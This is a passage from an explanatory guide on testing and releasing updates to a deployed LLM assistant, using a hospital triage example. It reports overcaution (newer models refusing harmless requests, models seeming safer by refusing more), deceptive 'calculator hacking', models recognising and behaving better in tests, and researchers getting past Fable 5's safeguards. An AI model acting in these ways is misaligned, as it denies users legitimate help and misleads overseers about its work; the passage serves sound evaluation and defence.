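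Running each case several times helps, but the firm also needs a rule for combining the runs. Suppose a version gives a bad answer to a particular message 10% of the time. It has a 59% chance of giving no bad answers in five runs (0.9⁵). If a single bad answer fails the case, comparing this version with an identical copy has a 24% chance of producing a negative flip on that message (0.59 × 0.41), compared with 9% if the firm runs each copy once. This strict rule catches more occasional failures but also creates more false flips. The firm should therefore rerun every case that flips, perhaps 20 times on each version, before treating the change as real.

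The firm should count each case only once in its statistics, however many times it runs the case, because repeated answers to the same message are not independent evidence.

Five runs of 1,000 cases on two versions produce 10,000 answers, so knowing in advance which cases are likely to flip would be useful. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested several predictors that take little compute, including the model's confidence and how far the update moved its answer, and found none that worked universally. Testing only the cases on which the model seems unsure would therefore risk missing flips.

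### An update with 35 repairs and 25 new failures

Suppose that the old version fails 40 of the 1,000 cases and the new one fails 30. The pass rate has risen from 96% to 97%. Comparing the results case by case gives more detail:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 935 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 5 |

The new version has repaired 35 cases and broken 25, so the negative flip rate is 2.5%.

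McNemar's test estimates whether such an improvement could be due to chance. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that the test ignores cases where both versions get the same result, because they don't help to show which version is better. That leaves 60 cases here, 35 repairs and 25 new failures. If the two versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, and a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.25). The firm therefore has no good evidence that the new version is better overall, but it can't conclude that the versions are equivalent either, since 60 cases changed.

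The test can also reveal a difference that is easy to miss in the totals. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares how models respond to different kinds of user pushback. Two kinds changed one model's answers at rates less than a percentage point apart. But for every ten questions where only one kind changed the answer, there were about three where only the other did.

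McNemar's test also works for parts other than the main model. *RAGFlip* (2026) uses it to compare two possible replacements for a document search tool. Of the queries that the old tool handled, the researchers count those that only one of the replacements fails on. The firm could choose a new search tool for the hospital's leaflets in the same way.

### Changes in the kind of response

An assistant can also start responding in a different way without any change in its pass rate. In Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, the authors define a drift statistic for this:

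drift = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn at random, and g is the kind of outcome a version produces for it, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, the firm measures drift by dividing the number of test cases where the two versions produce different outcomes by the total number. If 80 of the 1,000 cases differ, drift is 8%.

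Drift can be an improvement, since the new version may be right to hand more messages to a nurse. Abbas and colleagues use the statistic to find cases that someone should inspect. It would flag the swollen-calf message if the old version paged the nurse and the new one answered the patient itself. But it would miss a change from "call an ambulance" to "call the surgery in the morning" if both versions answered the patient, so the firm still has to score the content of the answers. The firm should also measure drift between two runs of the old version, because answers vary from run to run. If that drift is already 6%, a drift of 8% after the update is much less remarkable.

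### What the release gate should do

In the example with 60 changed cases, the update would pass a gate based only on the average and McNemar's test, because the average has improved and the test shows no significant decline. But both measures count a clumsy sentence and a missed blood clot as equal failures.

If all 25 new failures are long-winded answers to routine questions, and the 35 repairs include two missed emergencies, the firm should probably release the update. But if 13 of the new failures and only one of the repairs are urgent cases, the remaining cases have 12 new failures and 34 repairs. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for each group, in opposite directions. The new version is then clearly better at everyday work but clearly worse in emergencies, so the gate should block it, even though the two effects nearly cancel out in the combined test.

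Testing several groups separately raises the chance of a false alarm, as daily monitoring does, and the firm can again divide its significance threshold by the number of tests. With five groups, the usual 5% threshold becomes 1%, and the decline in emergencies is still significant.

One new failure can also be enough to block an update. A single flip can never be significant under McNemar's test, but if the old version handled the swollen-calf message properly in all 20 repeat runs and the new one failed 15 of 20, chance is not a reasonable explanation. The firm's contract then blocks the update, whatever else has improved.

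Abbas and colleagues give a more formal reason for such rules. They weigh some failures, such as a refund issued by mistake, against the system's benefits. For others, such as a severe clinical error, they set a limit on the probability, and no benefit elsewhere can make up for exceeding it. They also want these limits to hold for each affected group, because an acceptable average can hide a much higher failure rate among, say, patients writing in a second language. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, so the limits remain a matter of judgement. How severity is measured also matters in practice. In ODCV-Bench, several model families looked better or worse depending on whether researchers counted misconduct or averaged its severity.

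In *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for improving AI agents, each round produces one candidate, which the gate either promotes or discards after a check of its repairs and new failures. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, adds a third outcome. It runs both versions on a frozen safety test with a judge model chosen beforehand, applies an exact paired test, and returns "release", "block" or "escalate". It also produces a short record of the paired counts and the assumptions about the judge.

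The firm could escalate only the results that its rules can't settle. For example, a clinician might decide whether a new answer is dangerous or just different, or whether it is acceptable for an urgent case to fail in two of 20 runs when it used to fail in one. Someone with authority over the release should then make the decision by a fixed date, so that escalated problems aren't ignored.

### When the judge is the problem

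Han and colleagues tried their gate on ten pairs of models with 12 different judges, and it rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Switching to another paired statistical test changed the decision in only one of 96 comparisons, but switching judges often changed it. The number of judges that blocked an update ranged from none to 11 of the 12, depending on the pair, so the 56 rejections must have come from at least six of the ten pairs. The judges disagreed on each of those pairs, so the choice of judge could decide whether the update went out.

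Five people also labelled 300 cases without knowing the judges' verdicts, and they agreed closely with one another. Comparing the verdicts with these labels showed that some judges gave stable but uninformative results. In the extreme case, a judge that called every answer safe would be perfectly consistent but would never block anything.

A judge model can also change between tests. Suppose that in March the judge passed 95% of the old version's answers, and in September it passes 93% of the new version's. The firm then runs the September judge on the saved March answers, and it passes only 91% of them. The judge has become four points stricter, and the new version is two points better than the old one. To avoid mistaking a stricter judge for a worse model, the firm should score both versions' answers with the same judge at the same time. It should also keep a set of answers labelled by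 nurses and check the judge against it before every comparison.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven automated judges on 37,660 Chinese answers. On hostile prompts, judges that caught more unsafe answers tended to wrongly flag more safe ones, and none was best on every measure. The published materials include each judge's exact version, instructions and settings. The firm would need to record the same details to repeat its own test.

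Nurses should check the verdicts that the judge is unsure about, a random sample of the confident ones, and every urgent case that flips. The confident verdicts need checking because they can also be wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which describes a judge that passes on its uncertain cases, gives confident errors as a reason not to let any automated judge decide alone when the consequences are serious.

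### Wrongful refusals and overused tests

A model can look safer just by refusing more, so the firm also needs to test harmless cases and count any refusal there as a failure. Chishti and colleagues came across this problem when they asked for structured data from a prompt with missing information. An older, smaller Claude model produced the data, while three newer ones returned an empty result because of security concerns.

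One good test design is to pair each flawed problem with a closely matched valid one, as *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* does. A model that rejects everything then fails on all the valid problems. The hospital could pair a request for a fatal dose of paracetamol with a parent's question about what dose would be dangerous for a toddler. An update that starts refusing the parent's question as well has become worse at answering legitimate requests.

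A frozen test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time an update fails, the firm adjusts the system prompt and tries again, and after enough attempts the prompt may suit those 1,000 messages better than the ones patients send. *AgentDevel* seems vulnerable to this problem because it counts flips on what it labels training data. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one that reflects changes in use. The fixed set allows comparisons over time, and the fresh one shows whether an improvement extends to new messages. If the new version passes 97% of the fixed cases but only 91% of the fresh ones, while the old version passes about 95% of both, the firm has probably tuned its prompt to the test.

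### How little a clean result proves

Suppose the new version gets through 300 tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%.

If a version fails with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower at any higher failure rate. After 300 clean runs, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a good estimate of this upper limit. To show with the same confidence that a version fails no more than once in 10,000 runs, the firm would need about 30,000 clean runs, which would take a nurse 1,000 hours to mark at two minutes per answer.

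One failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit on the true failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Judge models can mark far more answers than a nurse can, but their mistakes weaken the result. If a judge notices only half the failures, 300 runs with no detected failures put the upper limit at about 2% instead of 1%.

The runs also have to be independent. Five answers to each of 60 messages make 300 runs, but they may provide little evidence about a 61st message that would always fail. The limit applies only to messages like those in the test. If the firm wrote all 300 cases in clear English, finding no failures is weak evidence about how the model would answer a frightened patient typing quickly with no punctuation.

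### Testing on real conversations

A frozen test set can't reveal failures that its cases don't trigger. Developers can look for these failures by replaying real conversations through the new version, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how the method works and how well it has predicted behaviour after release.

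Researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after each message, including the old model's reply. The new model then writes its own reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge model counts the known kinds. The researchers use the resulting rates as a forecast for the new model. After its release, they run the same judge on real conversations to check the forecast.

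The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API, including conversations with products like the hospital's assistant.

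The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as help with self-harm, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The simulation correctly predicted whether a category of disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused problems before, was right in seven of the 13 (54%). The forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes these figures to GPT-5.4 alone, but the paper's counts cover three releases. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

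The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to three cases involving extremist content. The older test found no unsafe answers of this kind in any release, so it couldn't predict a direction, and all three cases counted as misses. Without them, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the older test in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine. The simulation seems better at predicting large changes, which matter most, but there were only 13 of them.

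Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with a simple guess that every rate would stay the same as in the last release. The simulation's forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). They did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine that changed less. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, so OpenAI couldn't have used the simulation only where it works best.

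The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall when the rate roughly tripled. A forecast of no change would have been closer, off by a factor of about three.

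Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, including a different pipeline for generating replies, which OpenAI says it has since fixed. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, puts the typical error at a factor of 1.5. If the real number of cases were ten, an error of that size would mean predicting either 15 or between six and seven.

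The researchers acknowledged some weaknesses in their study. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

### What the simulation adds, and what it misses

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the simulation can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have detected it before release. But they checked this afterwards and for only one fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that the audit would catch the next new problem.

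The simulation has another advantage over ordinary tests, which models can often recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or a test, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of ordinary tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it, so realistic messages should give a more accurate picture of its usual behaviour. The hospital's tidy test messages may be easy to recognise too.

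Replaying conversations is harder when the assistant can act. For example, a new version of the hospital's assistant can't page real nurses during a test. OpenAI's researchers tried using another model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had little information, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could see the original session, a matching copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, among other things, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

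The method tests one reply at a time, so it could miss a problem that builds up over a long conversation. Williams and colleagues say that early experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. The simulation also depends on people using the new version much as they used the old one.

Rare failures remain hard to detect even with this much data. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

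Finding a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. With 700,000 clean conversations, the three-divided-by-n rule would put an upper limit of about one in 230,000 on the rate of a known failure. For unknown kinds, Williams and colleagues used a more cautious limit of about one in 35,000. They assumed that the audit would notice a new kind of behaviour only after at least ten examples, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. This limit holds only if the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times.

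### What outsiders can do

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat is a collection from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to publish their chats anonymously. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

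The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough comparison of suppliers, but not enough on its own to approve an update. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

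The software firm has better test data than WildChat in the messages patients have already sent. If the hospital's contracts and privacy rules allow it, the firm could replay a recent month of these messages with the new version before release. If none of 10,000 messages produces a particular failure, the firm can estimate that the failure occurs in at most about one in 3,300 similar messages. Because health messages are sensitive, the firm would have to remove identifying details and keep the replies from reaching patients or the nurse's pager. It should still run its frozen set as well, because an ordinary month may contain few emergencies.

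### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Testing a finished update is expensive. An alternative is to restrict the update in advance so that it can't break a requirement. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for developers who control a model's weights.

One method finds a region around the current weights in which every version of the model meets a given requirement. The developer can then retrain the model in any way and on any data. If the new weights fall outside the region, the method moves them to a nearby point inside it.

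For example, a filter with one weight might multiply a number measured from each message by that weight and block the message if the result is 5 or more. An abusive message measures 3, and a harmless one measures 2. With a weight of 2, they score 6 and 4, so the filter treats both correctly. Any weight from about 1.67 to just under 2.5 would also work. If retraining produces a weight of 2.8, the harmless message scores 5.6 and the filter wrongly blocks it. Lowering the weight to just under 2.5 fixes this.

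A real network has too many weights to check every combination. The method instead gives each weight a range and calculates the lowest and highest outputs those ranges could produce. If the worst of these outputs meets the requirement, so does every version of the model within the ranges. The method uses the weights, so it avoids the hair-trigger theorem, which applies only to people who test a model's answers without seeing its weights.

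The guarantee covers only the average over a population of messages, so a filter with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5% could still make all its errors on emergencies. A developer could add a separate requirement for emergencies and keep the weights inside both regions. The guarantee holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the population the model will serve, which rules out a hand-picked set. The score must also have fixed upper and lower limits.

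Because the developer has only a sample of cases, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and needs a safety margin. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin is √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N), where N is the number of cases and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 cases and β of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an average error rate of at most 5%, the worst version in the region must therefore score at most about 1.1% on the sample. With 10,000 cases, that limit rises to about 3.8%.

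The guarantee covers only what the model could already do, so an update that changes nothing satisfies it. A region that is too small limits how much the model can learn. This is a serious problem for large networks, because the calculated ranges widen with every layer and can become so conservative that the early layers hardly change.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on single layers that use embeddings from much larger language models to detect hate speech or judge sentiment, but not on a chat model. In a product like the hospital's, the nearest equivalent to those layers would be a filter that uses embeddings from the main model. The firm could retrain such a filter and keep the guarantee, but only until the developer updates the main model.

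## Releasing the update, and going back

An update that passes its release gate can still have rare faults that the tests missed. Suppliers therefore often release a new version in stages and keep the old one ready. How well this works depends on how many messages the supplier handles and whether the old version is still usable when someone wants to return to it.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the old version keeps answering patients while the new version receives a copy of each live message and writes an answer that the patient doesn't see. The firm then compares the two answers. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays past conversations, but a shadow run uses live messages on the servers that will run the new version after release. It can therefore also reveal slow responses and faults in routing or serving software.

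This suits the cloud host's upgrade of the serving software. For a day, the host could run the hospital's filter on both the old and the new software and list the messages that only one of them blocks. Nurses would then have to read only those messages.

As in a replay, the firm has to disconnect the new version's tools or replace them with stand-ins, because otherwise the ward would get every page twice. Patients reply to the old version's answers, so the firm never sees how a conversation with the new version would go. Running two models roughly doubles the cost, and if the new one comes from a different supplier, the hospital has to agree to share patients' messages with that supplier.

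### Canary release

In a canary release, the new version answers a small share of real users. Suppose a large supplier handles 200,000 turns a day (a turn is one message and its answer) and sends 5% of them, or 10,000, to a new version that fails badly once in every 10,000 turns. The chance of a day without a bad failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Over three days, that chance rises to 95%.

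A failure during the canary is only useful if somebody notices it. If monitoring has a 50% chance of catching each failure, the supplier needs six days for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the monitoring detects dangerous doses but never checks whether the nurse's pager went off, a longer canary won't reveal the broken pager.

The failures in a canary release happen to real patients. If monitoring catches half of all failures, the first one the supplier notices will be, on average, about the second to occur, whether it uses a canary or releases the update to everyone at once. The canary limits the harm that follows, while staff investigate and react. If they take a day, a canary produces about one more failure and a full release about 20. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had reached all its users before the company concluded that something was wrong.

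Small organisations get much less from a canary. The hospital receives about 10,000 messages a month, so a 5% canary would take five years to reach the 30,000 turns this example needs. Even using all the hospital's traffic would take three months. One month of its canary, about 500 messages, has a 95% chance of including a particular failure only if that failure affects at least 0.6% of messages. The software firm can do better by pooling results from all its hospitals, as long as it chooses the canary's patients at random and keeps each patient on one version throughout a conversation.

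### Stopping rules

As with the release gate, the firm should decide in advance what will stop the canary. One confirmed missed emergency should be enough.

For more common problems, the rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the old version wrongly refuses 0.5% of messages, or about 50 in every 10,000. Some days will have 40 refusals and others 60, so a rule that stopped the canary at 55 refusals a day would probably stop a harmless update within a week. With a limit of 75 a day, an unchanged refusal rate would trigger the rule less than once in 1,000 days, but a doubled rate would trigger it on more than 99% of days.

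The rules also need to set a minimum length for the canary, so that nobody releases the update to everyone after one quiet day. The person on duty should be able to stop the canary without calling a meeting, and it should stop automatically if the monitoring breaks.

### When rollback fails

Rollback works only if the old version is still available and the rest of the system still works with it. A firm that moves to a successor model six weeks before the developer's notice period ends has six weeks in which it can roll back, while waiting until the last day leaves it no old version to return to.

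The firm may also have changed other parts of the system to suit the new version. For example, if the new model is blunter about danger, the firm may have loosened the filter so that patients could read its warnings. If the firm then restores only the old model, that model runs behind a looser filter that nobody has tested with it. Restoring an old search model would also cause problems if the firm had rebuilt its leaflet database for the new one. The old model would look up the wrong leaflets, because the two models represent text with different numbers.

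The firm can avoid this by saving the model name, prompt, filter settings and search database as one set and restoring them together. Because going back is also an update, the firm should rehearse the rollback and send the urgent messages through the restored system.

A third problem is that going back can restore the flaw that the update fixed. If the cloud host removes a security patch because the filter has started to malfunction, the system is vulnerable again, and the host has to repair the new version quickly or block access some other way.

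### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A customer can also lose a model without notice, and then needs a fallback (a different model or procedure that takes over). On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

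The newsletter article *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 pm, requests to either model returned an error that directed users to Claude Opus 4.8. One executive, quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, said access had gone "inside ninety minutes", though it is unclear from the quotation when the ninety minutes began.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous, because less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Anthropic did not choose to retire or recall the model, and a supplier's promise of six months' notice does not protect against a government order.

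Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but they couldn't regain access to the withdrawn models by moving to another host. Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), relaying Forbes, reported prorated refunds for subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June.

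The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) confirms the return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, although the gap was closer to three weeks. Paid plans had originally included the model until 22 June. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* reports that Anthropic later extended this deadline several times, usually at short notice.

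Suppose the software firm had moved the hospital's assistant to Fable 5 that week. This would have been hasty, but such an order could equally apply to a model that customers have used for a year. On Friday evening, the firm would have had to turn the assistant off or switch to Opus 4.8. If it had already run its 1,000 cases on Opus 4.8 with the hospital's prompt and filter, it could have switched with some confidence. Otherwise, switching would have left patients with an untested assistant over the weekend. Fable 5 already passed some requests to Opus 4.8, including those its classifiers flagged as involving biology or chemistry, so tests of Fable 5 would have covered a little of Opus 4.8's behaviour by accident.

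Switching models can also require more than changing the model name. According to Claude Marketplaces, a website about Claude tools, software that calls Fable 5 directly has to handle a special signal when the model refuses, and the model's tokenizer, introduced around Opus 4.7, splits the same text into about 30% more tokens. Fable 5 also came with compulsory 30-day retention of customers' data. A fallback from another generation or supplier could therefore exceed a spending limit, or store patients' messages on terms the hospital hasn't accepted.

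A fallback can fail too. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes of elevated errors on 17 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. IsDown's incident list (2026) includes another incident about an hour after the suspension, but also several in the weeks before, so displaced Fable 5 users may not have caused it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to check how far they had integrated AI models and to consider business continuity. For the hospital, this could mean testing a second fallback from another supplier and keeping a plain form that sends every message to a nurse.

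Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 before bringing it back, so the returning system differed slightly from the one customers had tested. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. A firm with test results from early June therefore needed to retest before switching back.

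### Patching within hours

A staged release takes days, which may be too long when the update fixes a security flaw. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in 2026, Kevin Jones, head of information security at the drug company Bayer, said organisations had usually allowed seven to ten days for a patch if nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw. In that time they installed it on a few isolated systems, tested it, and moved on to systems connected to the internet. Vendors had told him that exploitation now begins six hours and 40 minutes after the patch appears.

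Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* gives no data for this figure, which is only the vendors' claim as relayed by a customer. The figure is also unlikely to apply to most flaws, since Michael Price of the security company VulnCheck says in the same article that attackers typically exploit "a small number" within 24 hours of publication. Short times are at least plausible, though. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Anthropic has reported that one of its models turned recently disclosed flaws into working exploits within hours.

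India's computer emergency response team responded to this threat with CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), which includes these timelines:

| Flaw | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, on internet-facing and most valuable systems | Contain immediately; patch, mitigate or remove exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
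| Critical and exposed to the outside | Patch, mitigate or remove exposure within one day |
| Attackers already exploit it, on internal systems | Patch or mitigate within one day, unless other documented controls are in place |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | Patch or mitigate within three days |
| High severity | Patch or mitigate within five days, according to risk |
| No patch available | Isolate the system, restrict access, disable the feature or take similar measures |

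Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*, calls the first of these a deadline, but CERT-In labels all of them "indicative". Andrey Lukashenkov of Vulners, a company that sells vulnerability data, argues that such limits conflict with time zones, approval chains and change controls in large organisations. He calls the result "a logistical nightmare" that could encourage rushed fixes. But an organisation can meet the 12-hour limit without a patch, by blocking access to the vulnerable system, which weakens his criticism.

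A bigger weakness for AI systems is the kind of checking CERT-In recommends after a patch. Its section on patching lists new scans, attempts to break in and configuration checks. These would show that the cloud host had closed the hole, but not whether the filter still lets through messages about breathlessness.

Installing patches quickly also conflicts with a common defence against tampering. Price recommends a cooldown period before organisations use new open-source packages, as well as signed packages and pinned versions. The hospital's filter runs on open-source serving software, so the host needs a rule for exceptions. The host could skip the cooldown for a fix to a serious flaw, but only after checking the publisher's signature.

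### Patch now or test first

A simple calculation helps to decide how long testing can delay a patch. Suppose that until the cloud host installs it, attackers have a 2% chance each day of exploiting the flaw, at a cost of 100 in whatever unit the organisation uses. Each day of waiting then has an expected cost of 2. The patch also has a 5% chance of causing a regression that costs 20, an expected cost of 1. If testing removed that risk entirely, it would be worth the delay only if it took less than:

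(5% × 20) ÷ (2% × 100) = 0.5 days

Now suppose the host can block outside access to the vulnerable part of the software, and this cuts the risk of exploitation to 0.1% a day. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.1 a day, so testing can take up to ten days. For this reason, it is often most useful to look for a temporary block first.

The ten-day break-even point applies to the whole test, but testing usually finds the most problems in its early hours. In the Friday example, a nurse needs about 3.3 hours to mark the answers to the urgent messages. Suppose this removes 80% of the regression risk, or 0.8. Without a block, the delay adds about 0.28, so the marking is worth doing before installing the patch. The remaining tests would remove only another 0.2, and waiting four more days for them, until Tuesday, would add 8 without the block and 0.4 with it. In both cases the host should install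 the patch on Friday and finish testing afterwards. For the same reason, the host should not run a three-day canary if it leaves most servers exposed.

The results depend heavily on guesses. If the daily risk of exploitation is 0.2% instead of 2%, and there is no block, the half-day becomes five days. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant, since it can jump within hours when attackers finish studying the patch. Blocking access is also a change to the system and may stop something that patients need. The model also leaves out the cost of the tests and the chance that attackers got in before the patch existed, in which case installing it won't remove them.

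The harm from a regression depends on how quickly somebody notices it and whether the update can be rolled back, which usually isn't safe for a security patch. Rating harm on a single scale also obscures who is harmed. The cloud host might lose customers over a leak of patients' messages, while a patient could die because the filter blocked her message. If the host chooses the numbers alone, it has little reason to give enough weight to the harm to patients from blocked messages, so the hospital should agree on the numbers with its suppliers before there is a flaw to patch.

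## What a supplier's patch does and does not fix

When a supplier announces that it has fixed a flaw, the hospital still needs to check whether the fix has reached every system that handles its patients' messages, whether it removes the cause of the flaw, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it really came from the supplier.

### Whether the patch reaches every system

A supplier that hosts a product can fix it for every customer at once. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that let an attacker steal a user's access to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to VentureBeat (2026), OpenAI finished fixing it by February 2026, and the details became public on 30 March. People who used Codex through the ChatGPT website didn't have to install anything. But customers can't test a hosted fix before it takes effect or decline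 it, as with OpenAI's late-night change to GPT-4o's system prompt.

When organisations run software themselves, a fix protects only those that install it. The security company Cyera found a serious flaw in Ollama, a popular open-source program for running models on one's own machines. Its advisory, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), explains that outsiders could read parts of a server's memory without a password. That memory could include users' messages, system prompts and access keys for other services.

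Cyera says about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. The Hacker News reports that the flaw "likely impacts" more than 300,000 servers, but some of those Cyera counted may already have had the fix. Security companies also disagree about Ollama's default settings, so operators should check their own servers. Cyera says Ollama accepts outside connections by default, while Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* says it accepts only local ones until the operator changes a widely used setting.

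According to Indusface, the fix came out on 25 February in Ollama 0.17.1, but the release notes didn't say that it fixed a security flaw. Cyera published its advisory on 5 May, 69 days later. If the hospital's cloud host had run the filter on Ollama, and its policy was to install security patches immediately but test all other updates first, it would have treated this release as an ordinary update. Meanwhile, anyone who compared the old code with the new could have found the flaw.

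Installing the patch stops further leaks but doesn't protect data that attackers have already taken. Cyera and Indusface advise operators to replace their keys and passwords if their servers were open to the internet. Patients' messages can't be replaced, so the hospital would also need to know whether anyone had read them.

Organisations are often slow to install patches, even for flaws that attackers are known to be using. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of such flaws, and Verizon's annual report on data breaches measures how quickly organisations fix them. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) and CyberScoop both report that the roughly 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

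Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, reports figures that look much better. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detection to fix, and reports that organisations had fixed 65% of instances within 28 days of CISA listing the flaw. An instance is probably one flaw on one machine, which would explain much of the difference. A company that patches 19 of its 20 vulnerable servers in nine days and the last one after 43 has a median of nine days per server, but takes 43 days to fix the flaw fully, and until then an attacker can still break in through the last server.

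Abbasi also reports that the number of instances rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million, and that organisations fixed more of them than ever. Organisations seem to have fallen behind because there was more to fix. The workload has probably grown since then. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, found that the number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026. The Verizon and Qualys figures cover software of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly operators patch AI servers.

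The hospital should ask the cloud host what share of its servers have the patch, because the host might say "we have patched" when only 19 out of 20 servers have it.

### Whether it removes the cause

A patch that corrects faulty code can stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The Ollama flaw involved model files whose stated size was larger than the data they contained. The patch compares the stated size with the actual size, so it should stop every file of this kind.

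A patch that blocks a reported prompt is much weaker than one that limits what the model can access. Suppose the hospital's assistant has a tool that looks up appointments, and a researcher finds a message that makes it reveal another patient's appointment. The software firm could add the wording of that message to its filter, but someone could get round this by rephrasing the message or translating it into another language. The firm could instead change the tool so that it returns only the records of the patient who is logged in. This protects other patients' records even if a new message gets the model to request them.

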